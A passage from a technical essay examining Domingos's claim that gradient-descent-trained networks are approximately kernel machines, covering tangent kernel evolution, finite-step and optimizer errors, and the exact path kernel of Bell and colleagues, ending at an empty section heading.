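Width alone does not guarantee any of this. In the example, S depends on z²/m, so a network with 100 units and a target of 20 ends with S at 4.47, more than double its starting value. Classifiers have this problem because their usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the score of the correct class grows, so the outputs have no finite value to settle at. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) reports a test with a network 2,000 units wide and six training points on a circle with alternating labels. Increasing the width made the initial tangent kernel more stable, but both the outputs and the kernel diverged during training.

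Experiments on the fixed kernel's predictions also cast doubt on it. In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) found that when they added a layer to a network and made the corresponding change to its kernel, the two prediction errors did not change in matching ways. They also found that a kernel that takes no account of training gave errors very close to those of the tangent kernel.

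Another drawback of the fixed kernel is that if no hidden unit changes appreciably, none can come to detect anything new. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a post on the LessWrong forum, makes this argument and adds that such a model could hardly benefit from fine-tuning, in which a network trained on one task learns another from less data. A commenter replied that the useful features might be combinations of many units, and that some combinations do change. The post's author accepted this and made the weaker claim that a fixed kernel allows the minimum possible transfer between tasks. The discussion also cites results from another study, which compared ordinary training with the solution given by the untrained network's kernel. The kernel solution was less accurate by 0.5 per cent on handwritten digits, 13 per cent on small photographs and 18 per cent on part of ImageNet,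 a larger photograph collection. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that the fixed kernel's disadvantage grows as the task gets harder.

### How far the kernel moves

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured the movement in networks of a practical kind. Their main subject was ResNet20, an image classifier, which they trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in ten and a hundred classes. They tabulated the tangent kernel between pairs of images at different times and compared the tables by a kernel distance:

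distance = 1 − Tr(AB) / √(Tr(A²) Tr(B²))

A and B are the two tables, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the tables, each read as one long list of numbers. The distance is therefore 0 if one table is a multiple of the other, so in the linear network above it stays at 0 however much S grows. In the parabola model, the inputs 1 and −2 have gradients 1 and −2 when the weight is 0, and both have gradient 2 when the weight is 1. The distance between the two kernels is 0.9 because training has changed the two gradients from opposite in sign to identical.

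To measure how much the kernel's change during training improved performance, Fort and colleagues trained a network normally up to some moment, froze the tangent kernel there, and continued training with the linear model it defines. The moment of freezing made a large difference, which it would not have done if the starting kernel were good enough. The kernel changed rapidly in the first few epochs, or passes through the training data, and within three to four epochs it outperformed the starting kernel by a factor of 3. After that it changed at a steady speed. A kernel frozen between 15 and 45 per cent of the way through training matched the performance of the fully trained network.

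These results count against the starting kernel as a description of such networks, but they also weaken the objection about timing. A good kernel was available well before training ended, and training could then be completed by solving a convex problem. That kernel was not available before training began, however, and the early stage is the least predictable part. Fort and colleagues also copied a partly trained network and continued training each copy on differently drawn batches of examples. Copies made in the first two or three epochs could end in different low-error regions of weight space, with a barrier of higher error on the straight line between them. The architecture, the data and even the starting weights therefore do not determine the path taken in training, on which the path kernel depends.

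More recent comparisons show how the kernel changes during training. Guo and colleagues computed the normalised tangent kernel, which divides out the length of each gradient, for small networks with three convolutional layers. They used 100 images of handwritten digits from MNIST and 100 images from CIFAR-10, with ten from each class. Similarities were mixed across classes before training, but afterwards they were high between images of the same class and near zero between images of different classes. The evidence is plots of these similarities for small samples rather than a measured distance, but it agrees with the earlier result. Morel (2026), in *An Interpolation Perspective on Neural Network Generalization*, slides for a talk on the same work, contrasts these changing kernels with the static kernel of the infinite-width limit.

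The blocks create a difficulty for the stored-examples reading. In the extreme case, the kernel equals 1 for two images of the same class and 0 otherwise. A kernel machine with this kernel classifies perfectly with any one stored image per class. The kernel already separates the classes, so computing it accomplishes nearly all of the classification, and the choice of stored examples doesn't affect the result.

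### Kernels taken from trained networks

If training improves the kernel, a kernel taken from a finished network should work well on its own. Researchers usually test this by computing the tangent kernel at the final weights and fitting new, constant coefficients to it by kernel ridge regression. The result is a different model from the network, as is the path-kernel machine of Incudini and colleagues.

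Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE*. Besides taking the kernel from a trained network, they trained a kernel directly by adjusting a network's weights to minimize KARE, without using the network's own output. KARE is a formula that uses the training targets and the table of kernel values to estimate a kernel machine's error on new data.

Schwab and colleagues trained a network with a single layer of 64 neurons on 1,000 examples, with or without noise, of an oscillating function of ten inputs, and averaged the results over ten runs. In every setting, the kernel from the trained network had a lower error on new data than the network itself, and the directly trained kernel had the lowest error. They also tested networks two or four layers deep and 32 to 128 units wide on MNIST and on Higgs, a particle-physics dataset, again with 1,000 training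 examples. For each architecture, the directly trained kernel beat both the network and the kernel taken from it. These are small problems, and Schwab and colleagues stress that the results depend on a good choice of the penalty λ.

They also tried keeping the network's output and using the kernel only to correct its remaining errors. The plain kernel machine consistently did better, and they suggest that the network's output is redundant once its kernel is known.

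In a larger example from materials science, Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026), in *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, studied a network that uses only the proportions of a compound's elements to predict the temperature at which it becomes superconducting. On a dataset of 16,414 compounds, they compared the network with kernel ridge regression using its tangent kernel, computed before and after training.

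| Method | Mean error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 2.11 K | 7.20 K |
| Kernel after training | 2.24 K | 7.61 K |
| Kernel before training | 21.7 K | 31.9 K |

The kernel after training nearly matches the network, but the tenfold gap between the two kernels probably overstates the value of training, because the untrained kernel is a very weak baseline. The network's average prediction was 17.5 K and its mean error was 2.11 K, so the true average cannot be above 19.6 K. Guessing 0 K for every compound would therefore have beaten the untrained kernel.

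### How a kernel can copy its network

Part of this success follows from algebra. Courtois and colleagues consider the common case of a network whose last layer is linear:

f(x) = W · P(x) + c

The network's output is f(x) = W·P(x) + c, where P(x) is the list of outputs from the last hidden layer, W is the list of weights applied to them, and c is a constant. The gradient of f with respect to W is P(x), and the gradient with respect to c is 1, so the tangent kernel's features include the network's own last hidden layer. A linear model that gives those features the weights W, the constant feature 1 the weight c, and every other feature a weight of zero has the same output as the network for every input.

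A kernel machine that stores only the training examples has less freedom than this, but it can still match the network's output on every training input. It can also match the network on other inputs if the gradients at the training inputs point in enough different directions. It can do this whether the network reached its answers by comparing examples or by a procedure that makes no comparisons.

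Courtois and colleagues checked their observation on the circle-and-disc task from the previous section. A support vector machine failed on the raw coordinates of the points but reached 100 per cent accuracy on the network's gradient features, with a boundary close to the network's own. The algebra had already guaranteed that a perfect linear separation existed in those features, because the network had classified every training point correctly. Guo and colleagues obtained similar boundaries for a circle and an ellipse. Experiments like these confirm that the features hold what the network learned, but they cannot show that the network works as a kernel machine. Cases in which the kernel beats the network are more informative, because a kernel that only copied the network could at best match it.

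### Are the features predefined?

This bears on Domingos's doubts about representation learning, which rest on his claim in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* that a network's features are "the gradients of a predefined function".

Only the function's formula is predefined. In the parabola model, the gradient's formula, x + wx², is known before training, but its values depend on w, which training sets. When w is 0, the tangent kernel between 1 and −2 is −2, so a small change in w that raises the output at 1 lowers it at −2. When w is 1, the kernel is 4, and the two outputs rise together. The same holds for the last hidden layer of a network. Its formula is fixed from the start, but an untrained network's gradients contain an untrained hidden layer. If the features were predefined in the ordinary sense, as a Gaussian kernel's are, the experiments above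 would have found no difference between the kernels before and after training.

Domingos's fallback, in the same passage, is that gradient descent only selects features from the space that the architecture provides. This is true of every method that adjusts the weights of a fixed architecture. When researchers say that a network has learned to detect edges or faces, they mean that training has found weights, among those the architecture allows, that make some units respond to edges or faces. This is representation learning, even if it is also called selection. His claim that the features are "predefined" is therefore false if the word refers to their values, and compatible with the view he was attacking if it refers to their formula. He may still be right that gradient descent is a poor way to search for representations, but the theorem has no bearing on how well it searches.

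### What a kernel found afterwards is good for

The objection about timing is limited because kernel methods have never required a fixed kernel. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* notes that kernels "may be predefined or learned", and learning them is an established area of research. The simplest methods adjust the width of a Gaussian kernel to suit the data. More flexible ones learn a matrix that stretches some directions of the input and shrinks others. A critic who rejects the path kernel merely because training shaped it would have to reject these methods too.

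The difference is one of degree, which Schwab and colleagues measure by dividing the number of adjustable parameters in a kernel by the number of its features. A Gaussian kernel has one adjustable width and infinitely many features, so the ratio is zero. A tangent kernel has one feature for each adjustable weight, so the ratio is one. Learning a Gaussian kernel's width leaves most of its behaviour fixed in advance, and the usual theory needs little adjustment. With a tangent kernel, training can reshape every feature. In both cases a researcher can freeze the learned kernel and fit constant coefficients to it, which restores the convex second stage. Domingos's theorem has no such stage, because the network's kernel and its loss derivatives change together throughout training.

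A kernel known only after training can also help explain what a network has learned. Kaplan and colleagues used the trained kernel to study what their network had learned about materials. They treated two compounds as close if small changes in the weights affected both predictions in similar ways. The compounds closest to CeCoIn₅, a superconductor, were mostly variants of it, with YbRh₂Si₂ a little further away. CeCoIn₅ and YbRh₂Si₂ share no elements, but both are heavy-fermion materials, in which electrons behave as if they were far heavier than normal. The training labels did not identify either compound as a heavy-fermion material.

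Grouping the compounds by this distance also recovered some known families of superconductors, although other groups were hard to name. The researchers named the groups themselves after looking at their members. Close compounds did not always have similar predictions either, and compounds almost zero distance apart could differ by about 20 K in the temperature at which they become superconducting.

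All of these successes were achieved with the tangent kernel at the end of training, which can be computed from the final weights alone. The path kernel also includes the early kernels that performed badly, and neither the materials study nor the tests by Schwab and colleagues used it. The final kernel can show which inputs the finished network treats alike, but using Domingos's formula to calculate how much each training example contributed to an answer still requires the tangent kernels and loss derivatives from the whole run.

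## Real optimizers: finite steps, minibatches, momentum and Adam

Domingos's formula is not exact for real training, even with a complete record of the run, because real training takes steps of finite length. In the parabola model, whose weight went from 0 to 1/2 to 1 in two steps, the kernel sum was x + 0.25x², while the trained model was x + 0.5x². At the training input, x = 1, the formula gives 1.25 and the model outputs 1.5.

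### The error of a finite step

This gap is the error from approximating an area with rectangles. As the weight w increases, the output at x = 1 increases at the rate 1 + w, so its total increase is the area under the line 1 + w between w = 0 and w = 1, which is 1.5. The kernel sum uses the rate at the start of each step for the whole step, which gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.25. This is too low because the rate rises during each step. If training went from w = 0 to w = 1 in four equal weight changes, the starting rates would be 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75, and the sum would be 1.375, so halving the weight changes halves the error from 0.25 to 0.125.

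Courtois and colleagues prove a general version of this. For gradient descent with step sizes ε₀, ε₁, ε₂ and so on, and a loss averaged over N examples, the trained model is

f(x) = f₀(x) − (1/N) Σₖ Σᵢ εₖ L′ᵢ(k) Kₖ(x, xᵢ) + O(Σₖ εₖ²)

The last term means the error is at most a constant times the sum of the squared step sizes. The proof expands the output at x around the weights at the start of each step. The part proportional to the weight change gives the tangent kernel, and the rest shrinks with the square of the weight change. In linear regression, the gradient of the output does not depend on the weights, so the formula is exact for steps of any size.

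The theorem leaves the constant unspecified, but Taylor's theorem supplies it. A step of size ε moves the weights by −ε∇L, and the error it leaves in the output at x is

½ ε² ∇L · B∇L

where B is the matrix of second derivatives of the output at x with respect to the weights, taken at some point along the step. The constant therefore depends on the size of the loss gradient and on how sharply the output at x bends as the weights change. In the parabola model B is x², so the error is small near x = 0 and large far from it. At x = −3, the formula gives −0.75 and the model outputs 1.5, so the formula gets even the sign wrong.

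Without the constant, the sum of squared step sizes is a poor guide. In Courtois and colleagues' circle-and-disc experiment, the 10,000 steps had size 0.01, so the sum is 1, as large as the outputs of 1 and −1 that the network had to learn. But the error also depends on the loss gradient, which usually shrinks as training succeeds. Suppose the curvature of the loss never exceeds h in any direction and the step size is at most 1/h. Each step then lowers the loss by at least ½ε|∇L|². Adding up the steps shows that the total error in the output at x is at most

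ε × M × (starting loss − final loss)

where M is the largest bend in the output at x. For the parabola model at x = 1, this bound is 0.45 and the actual error is 0.25. The bound does not grow with the number of steps, so a long run is no obstacle as long as each step is short enough.

### Are practical steps short enough?

In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos assumes that gradient descent steps are usually small, because the learning rate has to be quite small, for example 0.001, to avoid divergence.

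However, a run can avoid divergence without following a smooth curve. Suppose the loss near a minimum is ½hw², with curvature h. Gradient flow shrinks w smoothly towards 0, while gradient descent with learning rate ε multiplies w by 1 − εh at each step. If εh is 0.1, the two paths are nearly the same. If εh is 1.9, the multiplier is −0.9, so the weight jumps from one side of the minimum to the other while slowly approaching it. Divergence begins only when εh exceeds 2. A learning rate of 0.001 produces the jumping path if the curvature is 1,900, so a small learning rate does not guarantee a smooth path.

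Networks often train close to this limit. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen et al., 2021) reports that under full-batch gradient descent, the method in Domingos's theorem, the largest curvature of the loss tends to rise until it reaches about 2/ε and then hovers there. The loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer periods. A smaller learning rate raises the limit, so the curvature can rise further. Gradient descent does follow gradient flow when the learning rate is small enough, as Domingos's limit requires, but successful training is not evidence that the rate was that small. The bound above also fails at the edge of stability, because it needs εh to be at most 1.

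Overshooting doesn't by itself make the kernel sum inexact. Suppose we train the model wx on one example, x = 1 with target 2, using a step size of 1.9. Starting from 0, the weight goes to 3.8, then 0.38, then 3.46. This path is very different from gradient flow, but the kernel sum is exact after every step because the output is linear in the weight.

The error arises when training takes finite steps and the model's output is nonlinear in its weights. Suppose the weight of the parabola model increases by 0.1 and then decreases by 0.1. The model is back where it started, but the kernel sum has changed by −0.01x², because the output's slope with respect to the weight is larger at the start of the return step than at the start of the outward step. After a hundred such round trips, the kernel sum is wrong by x². A long oscillation can therefore build up a large error even if each step is short.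 Bell and colleagues remove this error by averaging the new input's gradient over each step, which is the basis of their exact path kernel.

The equivalence does not require training to start near the solution, although some critics argue that it does. They say a run that starts elsewhere may have to jump over a local minimum of the loss, where the slope is almost zero and the higher-order terms dominate. They are confusing the slope of the loss with the slope of the output. Where the gradient of the loss is zero, gradient descent does not move, so it adds no error. The linear model satisfies the formula exactly even when its weight starts at a million. Under gradient flow, the formula also holds for a run that gets stuck in a poor local minimum, because it describes whatever model training produced.

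The argument identifies two real problems, but neither depends on the distance between the start and the solution. First, jumping over a barrier takes a long step, and long steps cause large errors wherever the output bends. Second, the slope of the output with respect to the weights can vanish at a particular input, leaving only the higher-order terms. When the parabola model's weight is 1/2, this slope is zero at x = −2, so the kernel sum shows no change there in the second step, although the actual output rises from −0.5 to 0.

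### Minibatches and the average model

Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random sample of the examples, called a minibatch. Domingos handles this by multiplying each example's term by 1 if the minibatch includes it and by 0 otherwise. This also works for the finite-step formula, since Taylor's theorem applies to a step from any minibatch. The resulting formula describes a single run, with its particular sequence of minibatches.

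Guo and colleagues, in their paper on interpolation formulas, instead describe the average over all the possible sequences. They replace the discrete steps with a random process in continuous time:

dw = −∇L dt + √ε Σ^½ dW

The first term is gradient flow on the full dataset. The second adds random jitter, where W is Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement, and the matrix Σ is the covariance of the minibatch gradients, which measures how much they vary from sample to sample. The process does not follow any actual run closely. It is accurate only for averages: for any sufficiently smooth function of the weights, its average differs from that of SGD by at most a constant times ε, at every step up to a fixed training time. Applying this to the output at x gives

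E[f(x)] = f₀(x) − E[(1/N) Σᵢ ∫ L′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt] + O(ε)

where E means the average over the random process. This is Domingos's integral formula with averages added.

The formula describes the average over all the possible draws, but anyone who uses the model has the result of just one. That result can depend on the order of the examples. Suppose the parabola model starts at w = 0 and takes two steps of size 0.1, one on the example x = 1 with target 1 and one on the example x = 2 with target 2. The final output at x = 3 is 2.83 if the x = 1 example comes first and 2.42 if it comes second.

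Guo and colleagues, in their second-order paper, prove a bound on how far a single run can be from the average. The bound is proportional to √ε, to the size of the minibatch noise, and to the sensitivity of the output at x to the weights. If ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1, so a single run's random deviation can easily exceed the errors of order ε that the formula for the average leaves out.

Larger minibatches reduce the noise, as Guo and colleagues confirmed by training a small classifier on 800 points from two interlocking crescents. They trained it 20 times from the same starting weights at each of seven batch sizes, from 4 to 800, with a step size of 0.05 and 3,000 updates. The spread of the outputs between runs fell steadily as the batch size grew, and almost vanished when each batch contained all 800 points. It fell most near the boundary between the classes.

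The bound depends on the quantities that affect the spread, but it is too large to be useful for a run of this length. It contains the factor exp(2CT), where T is the training time and C is at least the bound on the loss curvature. Here T is 3,000 × 0.05 = 150, so even if C were only 1, the factor would be about 10¹³⁰.

### Momentum, RMSprop and Adam

Domingos thought his theorem would probably extend to other variants of gradient descent but left the proof as an open problem. Guo and colleagues derived formulas for momentum, RMSprop and Adam. Momentum adds a decaying share of earlier gradients to each step. RMSprop keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradients and divides that weight's step by the square root of that average, so weights with large recent gradients take smaller steps. Adam, a widely used optimizer, combines the two.

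All of the formulas are sums over training examples in which a loss derivative multiplies a comparison of gradients. The comparisons differ as follows.

| Optimizer | New input's gradient | Training example's gradient | Rescaled weight by weight | Order of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | at time t | at time t | no | ε |
| Momentum | at time t | at earlier times s | no | ε |
| RMSprop | at time t | at time t | yes | ε |
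| Adam | at time t | at earlier times s, and at t | yes | √ε |

Under RMSprop, the similarity between two inputs at each moment is still a proper kernel. The optimizer divides each term of the dot product by a positive number that does not depend on either input, so the result is symmetric and positive semi-definite. But the rescaling can change which inputs count as similar. If two inputs have gradients (1, 2) and (2, −2), their dot product is −2, but it becomes +1 when the optimizer divides the second term by 4. A training step on one input that would have lowered the output at the other now raises it. The similarity therefore depends on the optimizer as well as the architecture and data.

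Momentum does more damage. Its formula contains the product

Kₜ,ₛ(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x) at time t · ∇f(xᵢ) at an earlier time s

multiplied by a factor that decays as the gap between s and t grows. In the parabola model, suppose that w is 0 at time s and 1/2 at time t. For a new input at 1 and a stored example at 2, the product is 1.5 × 2 = 3. For a new input at 2 and a stored example at 1, it is 4 × 1 = 4, so the comparison is not symmetric. It can even be negative between an input and itself. The gradient at x = −2 is −2 when w is 0 and +2 when w is 1, so its product across those two times is −4. This comparison therefore isn't a kernel. Adam's formula has the same defect in its momentum term.

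How much this matters depends on how much the gradients change while the optimizer still gives them weight. With the common setting β = 0.9, where β is the fraction of the accumulated gradient that each step retains, a gradient keeps about 35 per cent of its original weight after ten steps and about 0.5 per cent after fifty. If the tangent kernel hardly changes over a few dozen steps, the comparison is nearly symmetric. The asymmetry is likely to be larger early in training, when Fort and colleagues saw the kernel change fastest.

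The error orders also depend on assumptions about β. Guo and colleagues define a forgetting rate, (1 − β)/ε, which measures how quickly old gradients lose influence per unit of training time. For RMSprop, they assume that this rate stays bounded as the step size ε goes to zero. With ε = 0.001 and β = 0.999, the rate is 1. If ε falls to 0.0001, β has to rise to 0.9999 to keep the rate at 1. Practitioners commonly reduce the step size without changing β, and the rate then grows without limit as ε shrinks.

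Adam has two such rates. The theorem allows the momentum rate to grow, but more slowly than 1/ε. If β is fixed at 0.9, the rate grows in proportion to 1/ε, which is just outside the theorem's assumption. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that β is a fixed constant in practice, and they attribute Adam's larger error to gradient noise that enters the momentum and then feeds back into the weights. Reducing ε a hundredfold reduces an error of order ε a hundredfold, but an error of order √ε only tenfold.

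All four theorems require smooth networks, so they do not fully cover ReLU networks. A ReLU network is smooth as long as none of its units switches on or off, but training may cross these switching points repeatedly. Guo and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Second-order corrections

The second-order paper makes part of the error explicit. For full-batch gradient descent, it starts from a smooth path that follows the discrete steps more closely than gradient flow does:

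dw/dt = −∇L − (ε/2) H∇L

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Integrating the output along this path gives Domingos's integral plus a second sum over the training examples, which has the same loss derivatives but a different comparison:

K^cur(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · H∇f(x′)

This curvature-weighted comparison gives more weight to directions in which the loss curves strongly. A factor of ε/2 multiplies the whole sum, and the remaining error is of order ε². (Courtois and colleagues' error involves the bend in the output instead, because they evaluate the gradients only at the start of each step, while Guo and colleagues integrate along a smooth curve.)

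In the parabola model, if we approximate the integrals from the three weights 0, 1/2 and 1, counting each end half as much as the middle one, Domingos's term is 1.20 at x = 1. The curvature correction adds 0.17, for a total of 1.37. The model outputs 1.5, so the correction removes more than half of the error, even with two very large steps.

K^cur is not always a proper dot product, so the new comparison is not in general an alignment in "a different Hilbert space", as Guo and colleagues describe it. K^cur is symmetric, but it can be negative between an input and itself when the loss curves downwards in some directions. In the parabola model, the second derivative of the loss is −0.875 at w = 0, so K^cur(1, 1) is also −0.875.

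The defect is easy to repair. Both sums have the same loss derivatives, so the two comparisons can be added to give ∇f(x) · (I + (ε/2)H)∇f(x′), where I is the identity matrix. This is a proper kernel unless the loss curves downwards by 2/ε or more in some direction. In the parabola model, its value for the input 1 paired with itself is 0.88 at the start of training. For full-batch gradient descent with moderate steps, the corrected formula therefore still describes a kernel machine at each instant, with a slightly altered kernel. A learning-rate schedule makes little difference to this, because it multiplies the terms by factors that vary over time but are the same for all inputs.

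With minibatches, a further term appears:

(ε/2) E[∫ Tr(BΣ) dt]

As before, B is the bend in the output at x, Σ is the covariance of the minibatch gradients, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. The term arises because the output curves as the weights change, so jitter in the weights can shift the average output even when the jitter itself averages to zero. For example, if the weight of the parabola model is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, the weight's average error is zero, but the average output rises by 0.005x².

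We can divide this noise term among the training examples because the covariance is built from their gradients. An example's share depends on how far its gradient lies from the dataset's average gradient, and on how the output at x curves in that direction. This share may be a useful measure of influence, but it isn't a similarity between x and the example, since it doesn't involve comparing the gradient at x with the gradient at that example.

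Guo and colleagues tested the predicted error orders on a small network with smooth activations, trained to fit sin(2x) + 0.4 sin(x) from 20 points between −2 and 2. They used full-batch gradient descent for a training time of 2, with step sizes ε from 0.005 to 0.1 (400 to 20 steps). The error was proportional to ε after they subtracted Domingos's term, and to ε² after they also subtracted the curvature term. Errors were larger at inputs outside the range of the training data but shrank at the same rate.

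For SGD, they ran 20 trials at each step size and measured the error at x = 1.2. Without the corrections, the median error grew roughly in proportion to ε. With them, it was broadly consistent with ε² scaling, though the trials varied visibly. These experiments are good checks of the algebra, but they use a tiny network and very short training, so they do not show how large the errors are for a large network trained for a long time near the edge of stability.

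### Is it still interpolation?

Guo and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion to the critics. Morel writes in his slides that "Higher-order terms still preserve the interpolation structure" and that minibatch noise does not destroy the path-kernel representation. He uses "interpolation" to mean that the network stores its training errors along the path its parameters take during training, and predicts by adding those errors up with coefficients that depend on the new input. Different optimizers change these coefficients.

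This description is fair for the leading terms and the curvature correction. Momentum makes the comparison asymmetric, but the formula is still a sum of training errors, each multiplied by a number that depends on the new input x and the training example. The description does not fit the noise term, in which no training error multiplies a comparison with x. The word "interpolation" is also loose, because the weights can be negative and need not add up to 1, so the prediction can lie far outside the range of the training targets.

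Under the looser claim, researchers can still study how individual examples influenced a model. But theorems about kernel machines do not apply, because momentum and Adam do not yield a true kernel even at a single instant of training.

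## The exact path kernel: a repair for classifiers

Bell and colleagues accept the strict definition of a kernel machine, with constant coefficients, a constant bias term and a symmetric kernel, and try to meet it for finite networks and finite training steps. Their theorem covers classifiers trained by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. It depends on a new kernel, the exact path kernel, and on some careful choices about what counts as an input and what counts as the network's output. Bell and colleagues published it in the proceedings of a July 2023 workshop on topology, algebra and geometry in machine learning. (Copies in circulation have a footer naming the main volume of ICML, the conference that hosted the workshop.)

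### Following the output along a step

A step of gradient descent moves the weights from wₛ to wₛ₊₁ in one jump. Bell and colleagues join the two by a straight line,

wₛ(t) = wₛ + t(wₛ₊₁ − wₛ), with t running from 0 to 1

and follow the output at a new input x along it. The network never has these intermediate weights during training, so the line is purely a device for calculation. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the rate of change added up over an interval gives the total change. The output at x therefore changes over the step by exactly

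[∫ ∇f(x; wₛ(t)) dt] · (wₛ₊₁ − wₛ)

The training examples enter through the second factor. Gradient descent computes the weight change once, from the gradients at the start of the step, so the training gradients stay fixed while the new input's gradient varies along the line. Substituting the update rule and adding up the steps gives

f(x) = f₀(x) − ε Σₛ Σᵢ L′ᵢ(s) [∫ ∇f(x; wₛ(t)) dt] · ∇f(xᵢ; wₛ)

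The finite-step version of Domingos's formula uses the new input's gradient at the start of each step. The exact path kernel instead uses the average of the new input's gradient over the step, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

The one-weight model f = wx + (w²/2)x² shows the effect. Its gradient is x + wx², and two training steps took w from 0 to 1/2 and then to 1.

| Step | Gradient at x, start of step | Gradient at x, averaged over the step | Weight change | Change in output |
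|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | x + 0.25x² | 0.5 | 0.5x + 0.125x² |
| 2 | x + 0.5x² | x + 0.75x² | 0.5 | 0.5x + 0.375x² |

The changes add up to x + 0.5x², which is exactly the trained model. The gradients at the start of each step gave only x + 0.25x².

A computer has to approximate the integral with a sum over a finite number of points. The paper's algorithm uses T evenly spaced points, beginning at the start of each step. For the one-weight model this gives x + (0.5 − 0.25/T)x², so the coefficient of x² is 0.25 with one point, 0.475 with ten and 0.4975 with a hundred. A single point in the middle of each step would give exactly 0.5, because this gradient is linear in the weight. The number of points needed therefore depends partly on their positions.

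### Two copies of every input

The formula still uses an averaged gradient for the new input but a starting gradient for the stored example, so the comparison is not symmetric. In step 1 of the one-weight model, a new input at 1 and a stored example at 2 give 1.25 × 2 = 2.5, but swapping their positions gives 3 × 1 = 3.

Bell and colleagues restore the symmetry by attaching a tag to each input that determines its features. Stored training examples have tag 1, and their features are their gradients at the start of the step. All other inputs have tag 0, and their features are their gradients at each point along the step. The exact path kernel is the dot product of these features, integrated over the step. Because one rule assigns features to both arguments, the kernel is symmetric and positive semi-definite.

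The drawback is that the same input has two feature vectors, one as a stored example and one as a new input. In step 1, the similarity of the input 1 to itself is 1 if both copies are stored examples, 1.25 if one is stored and the other new, and about 1.58 if both are new. The formula matches the network only for queries with tag 0. If the query at 1 has tag 1, the formula gives 1.25 after both steps, while the network outputs 1.5.

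The paper's appendix assigns the features differently, by checking whether an input belongs to the training set. Taken literally, this would make the kernel machine's output jump from 1.25 at x = 1 to almost 1.5 right beside it, so the equivalence would fail at the training points. The main text avoids this by treating the tag as separate from the input.

A deeper problem is that tags can repair almost any asymmetric comparison. Suppose a formula takes the dot product of a list A(x) for a new input with a different list B(xᵢ) for a stored example. If A supplies the features for tag 0 and B the features for tag 1, the result is a valid kernel. The same construction works for momentum, which compares gradients from different times.

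So does the loss-weighted kernel of Chen and colleagues, which Bell and colleagues reject because it is asymmetric. A stored example's features would be its gradients multiplied by its loss derivatives, and every coefficient would be −1 for any loss, including squared error. Anyone who accepts the tag therefore has no reason to apply it only to classifiers.

Tags satisfy the wording of the definition, but the usual error bounds in kernel theory assume that the training inputs and the new inputs come from the same distribution. Tags violate that assumption because they leave the two groups with no members in common.

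### Where the network ends and the loss begins

They make the bias term constant by starting the last layer at zero, which gives every class the same probability for every input. The bias term is the logarithm of that probability, about −1.10 for three classes and −2.30 for ten. The gradients for earlier layers pass through the last layer, so they are zero at the start, and the first step changes only the last layer.

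The coefficients are constant because Bell and colleagues treat log-probabilities as the network's outputs. A classifier normally computes a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. If the softmax and the logarithm are counted as part of the network, the loss on an example is minus the output for the correct class. Its derivative is −1 for that output and 0 for the others, however well or badly the network is doing.

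They point out that the result fails if the softmax is counted as part of the loss instead of the model. The weights are the same at every training step either way, so whether a given network counts as a kernel machine depends on which description someone chooses.

Suppose a small classifier gives "plus" the score z = wx, so that the probability of "plus" is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training it on one example, x = 1 with label "plus", raises p on that example from 0.5 towards 1.

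| Output | Quantity for the training example | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Loss derivative | −0.5 | −0.01 |
| Score | Tangent kernel with itself | 1 | 1 |
| Log-probability | Loss derivative | −1 | −1 |
| Log-probability | Tangent kernel with itself | 0.25 | 0.0001 |

The factor 1 − p shrinks as the model learns the example. In the first description, it is the size of the loss derivative, and the kernel stays fixed because the score is linear in the weight. In the second, it is part of the gradient, so the kernel shrinks. The factor is squared in the last row because the example is compared with itself. The exact path kernel's values therefore depend on how much the model still had to learn about the stored example, a fault it shares with the loss-weighted kernel.

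The definition in Domingos (2020) allows a fixed function to act on the kernel sum, so an ordinary kernel classifier can compute a score and then convert it into a probability. Bell and colleagues require the kernel sum to equal the log-probability itself, so the kernel must also include the effect of the softmax.

With several classes, the kernel also depends on the labels. Training on an image of a 3 changes the probability the model assigns to 7, because the probabilities sum to 1. The proof in the appendix leaves out this effect, because it treats each output separately and gives an example the coefficient 0 for every class but its own. The paper's algorithm includes the effect by comparing every output at one input with every output at the other. To express this as a single ordinary kernel, the kernel has to compare pairs of an input and a class, so the pair stored for a training example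 contains its label.

Even with all these choices, the paper's construction gives only a sum of kernel machines for squared error. In the one-weight model, the exact kernels with the training example are x + 0.25x² for step 1 and 1.5x + 1.125x² for step 2, and their coefficients are 1/2 and 1/3. The kernels weighted by these coefficients add up to x + 0.5x², which is not a multiple of their unweighted sum, 2.5x + 1.375x². Minibatches cause the same difficulty for classifiers, because an example's coefficient is ε in steps that use it and 0 in the others. Bell and colleagues are right that their step-by-step formula covers stochastic gradient descent, but minibatches violate their condition for merging the steps into one kernel machine.

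### A coefficient counted twice

The theorem that merges the steps contains a slip as printed. It applies the coefficient twice, first to the kernel for each step and then to the combined kernel formed by adding up the steps. For the correct class the coefficient is ε, so the printed formula has ε² where it should have ε. With a step size ε of 0.01, it would give only a hundredth of what training added to the output.

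The proof in the appendix counts the coefficient once, and removing it from the combined kernel corrects the theorem. Bell's doctoral dissertation, *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), repeats the doubled version. The error is notational and does not affect the argument.

### The experiments

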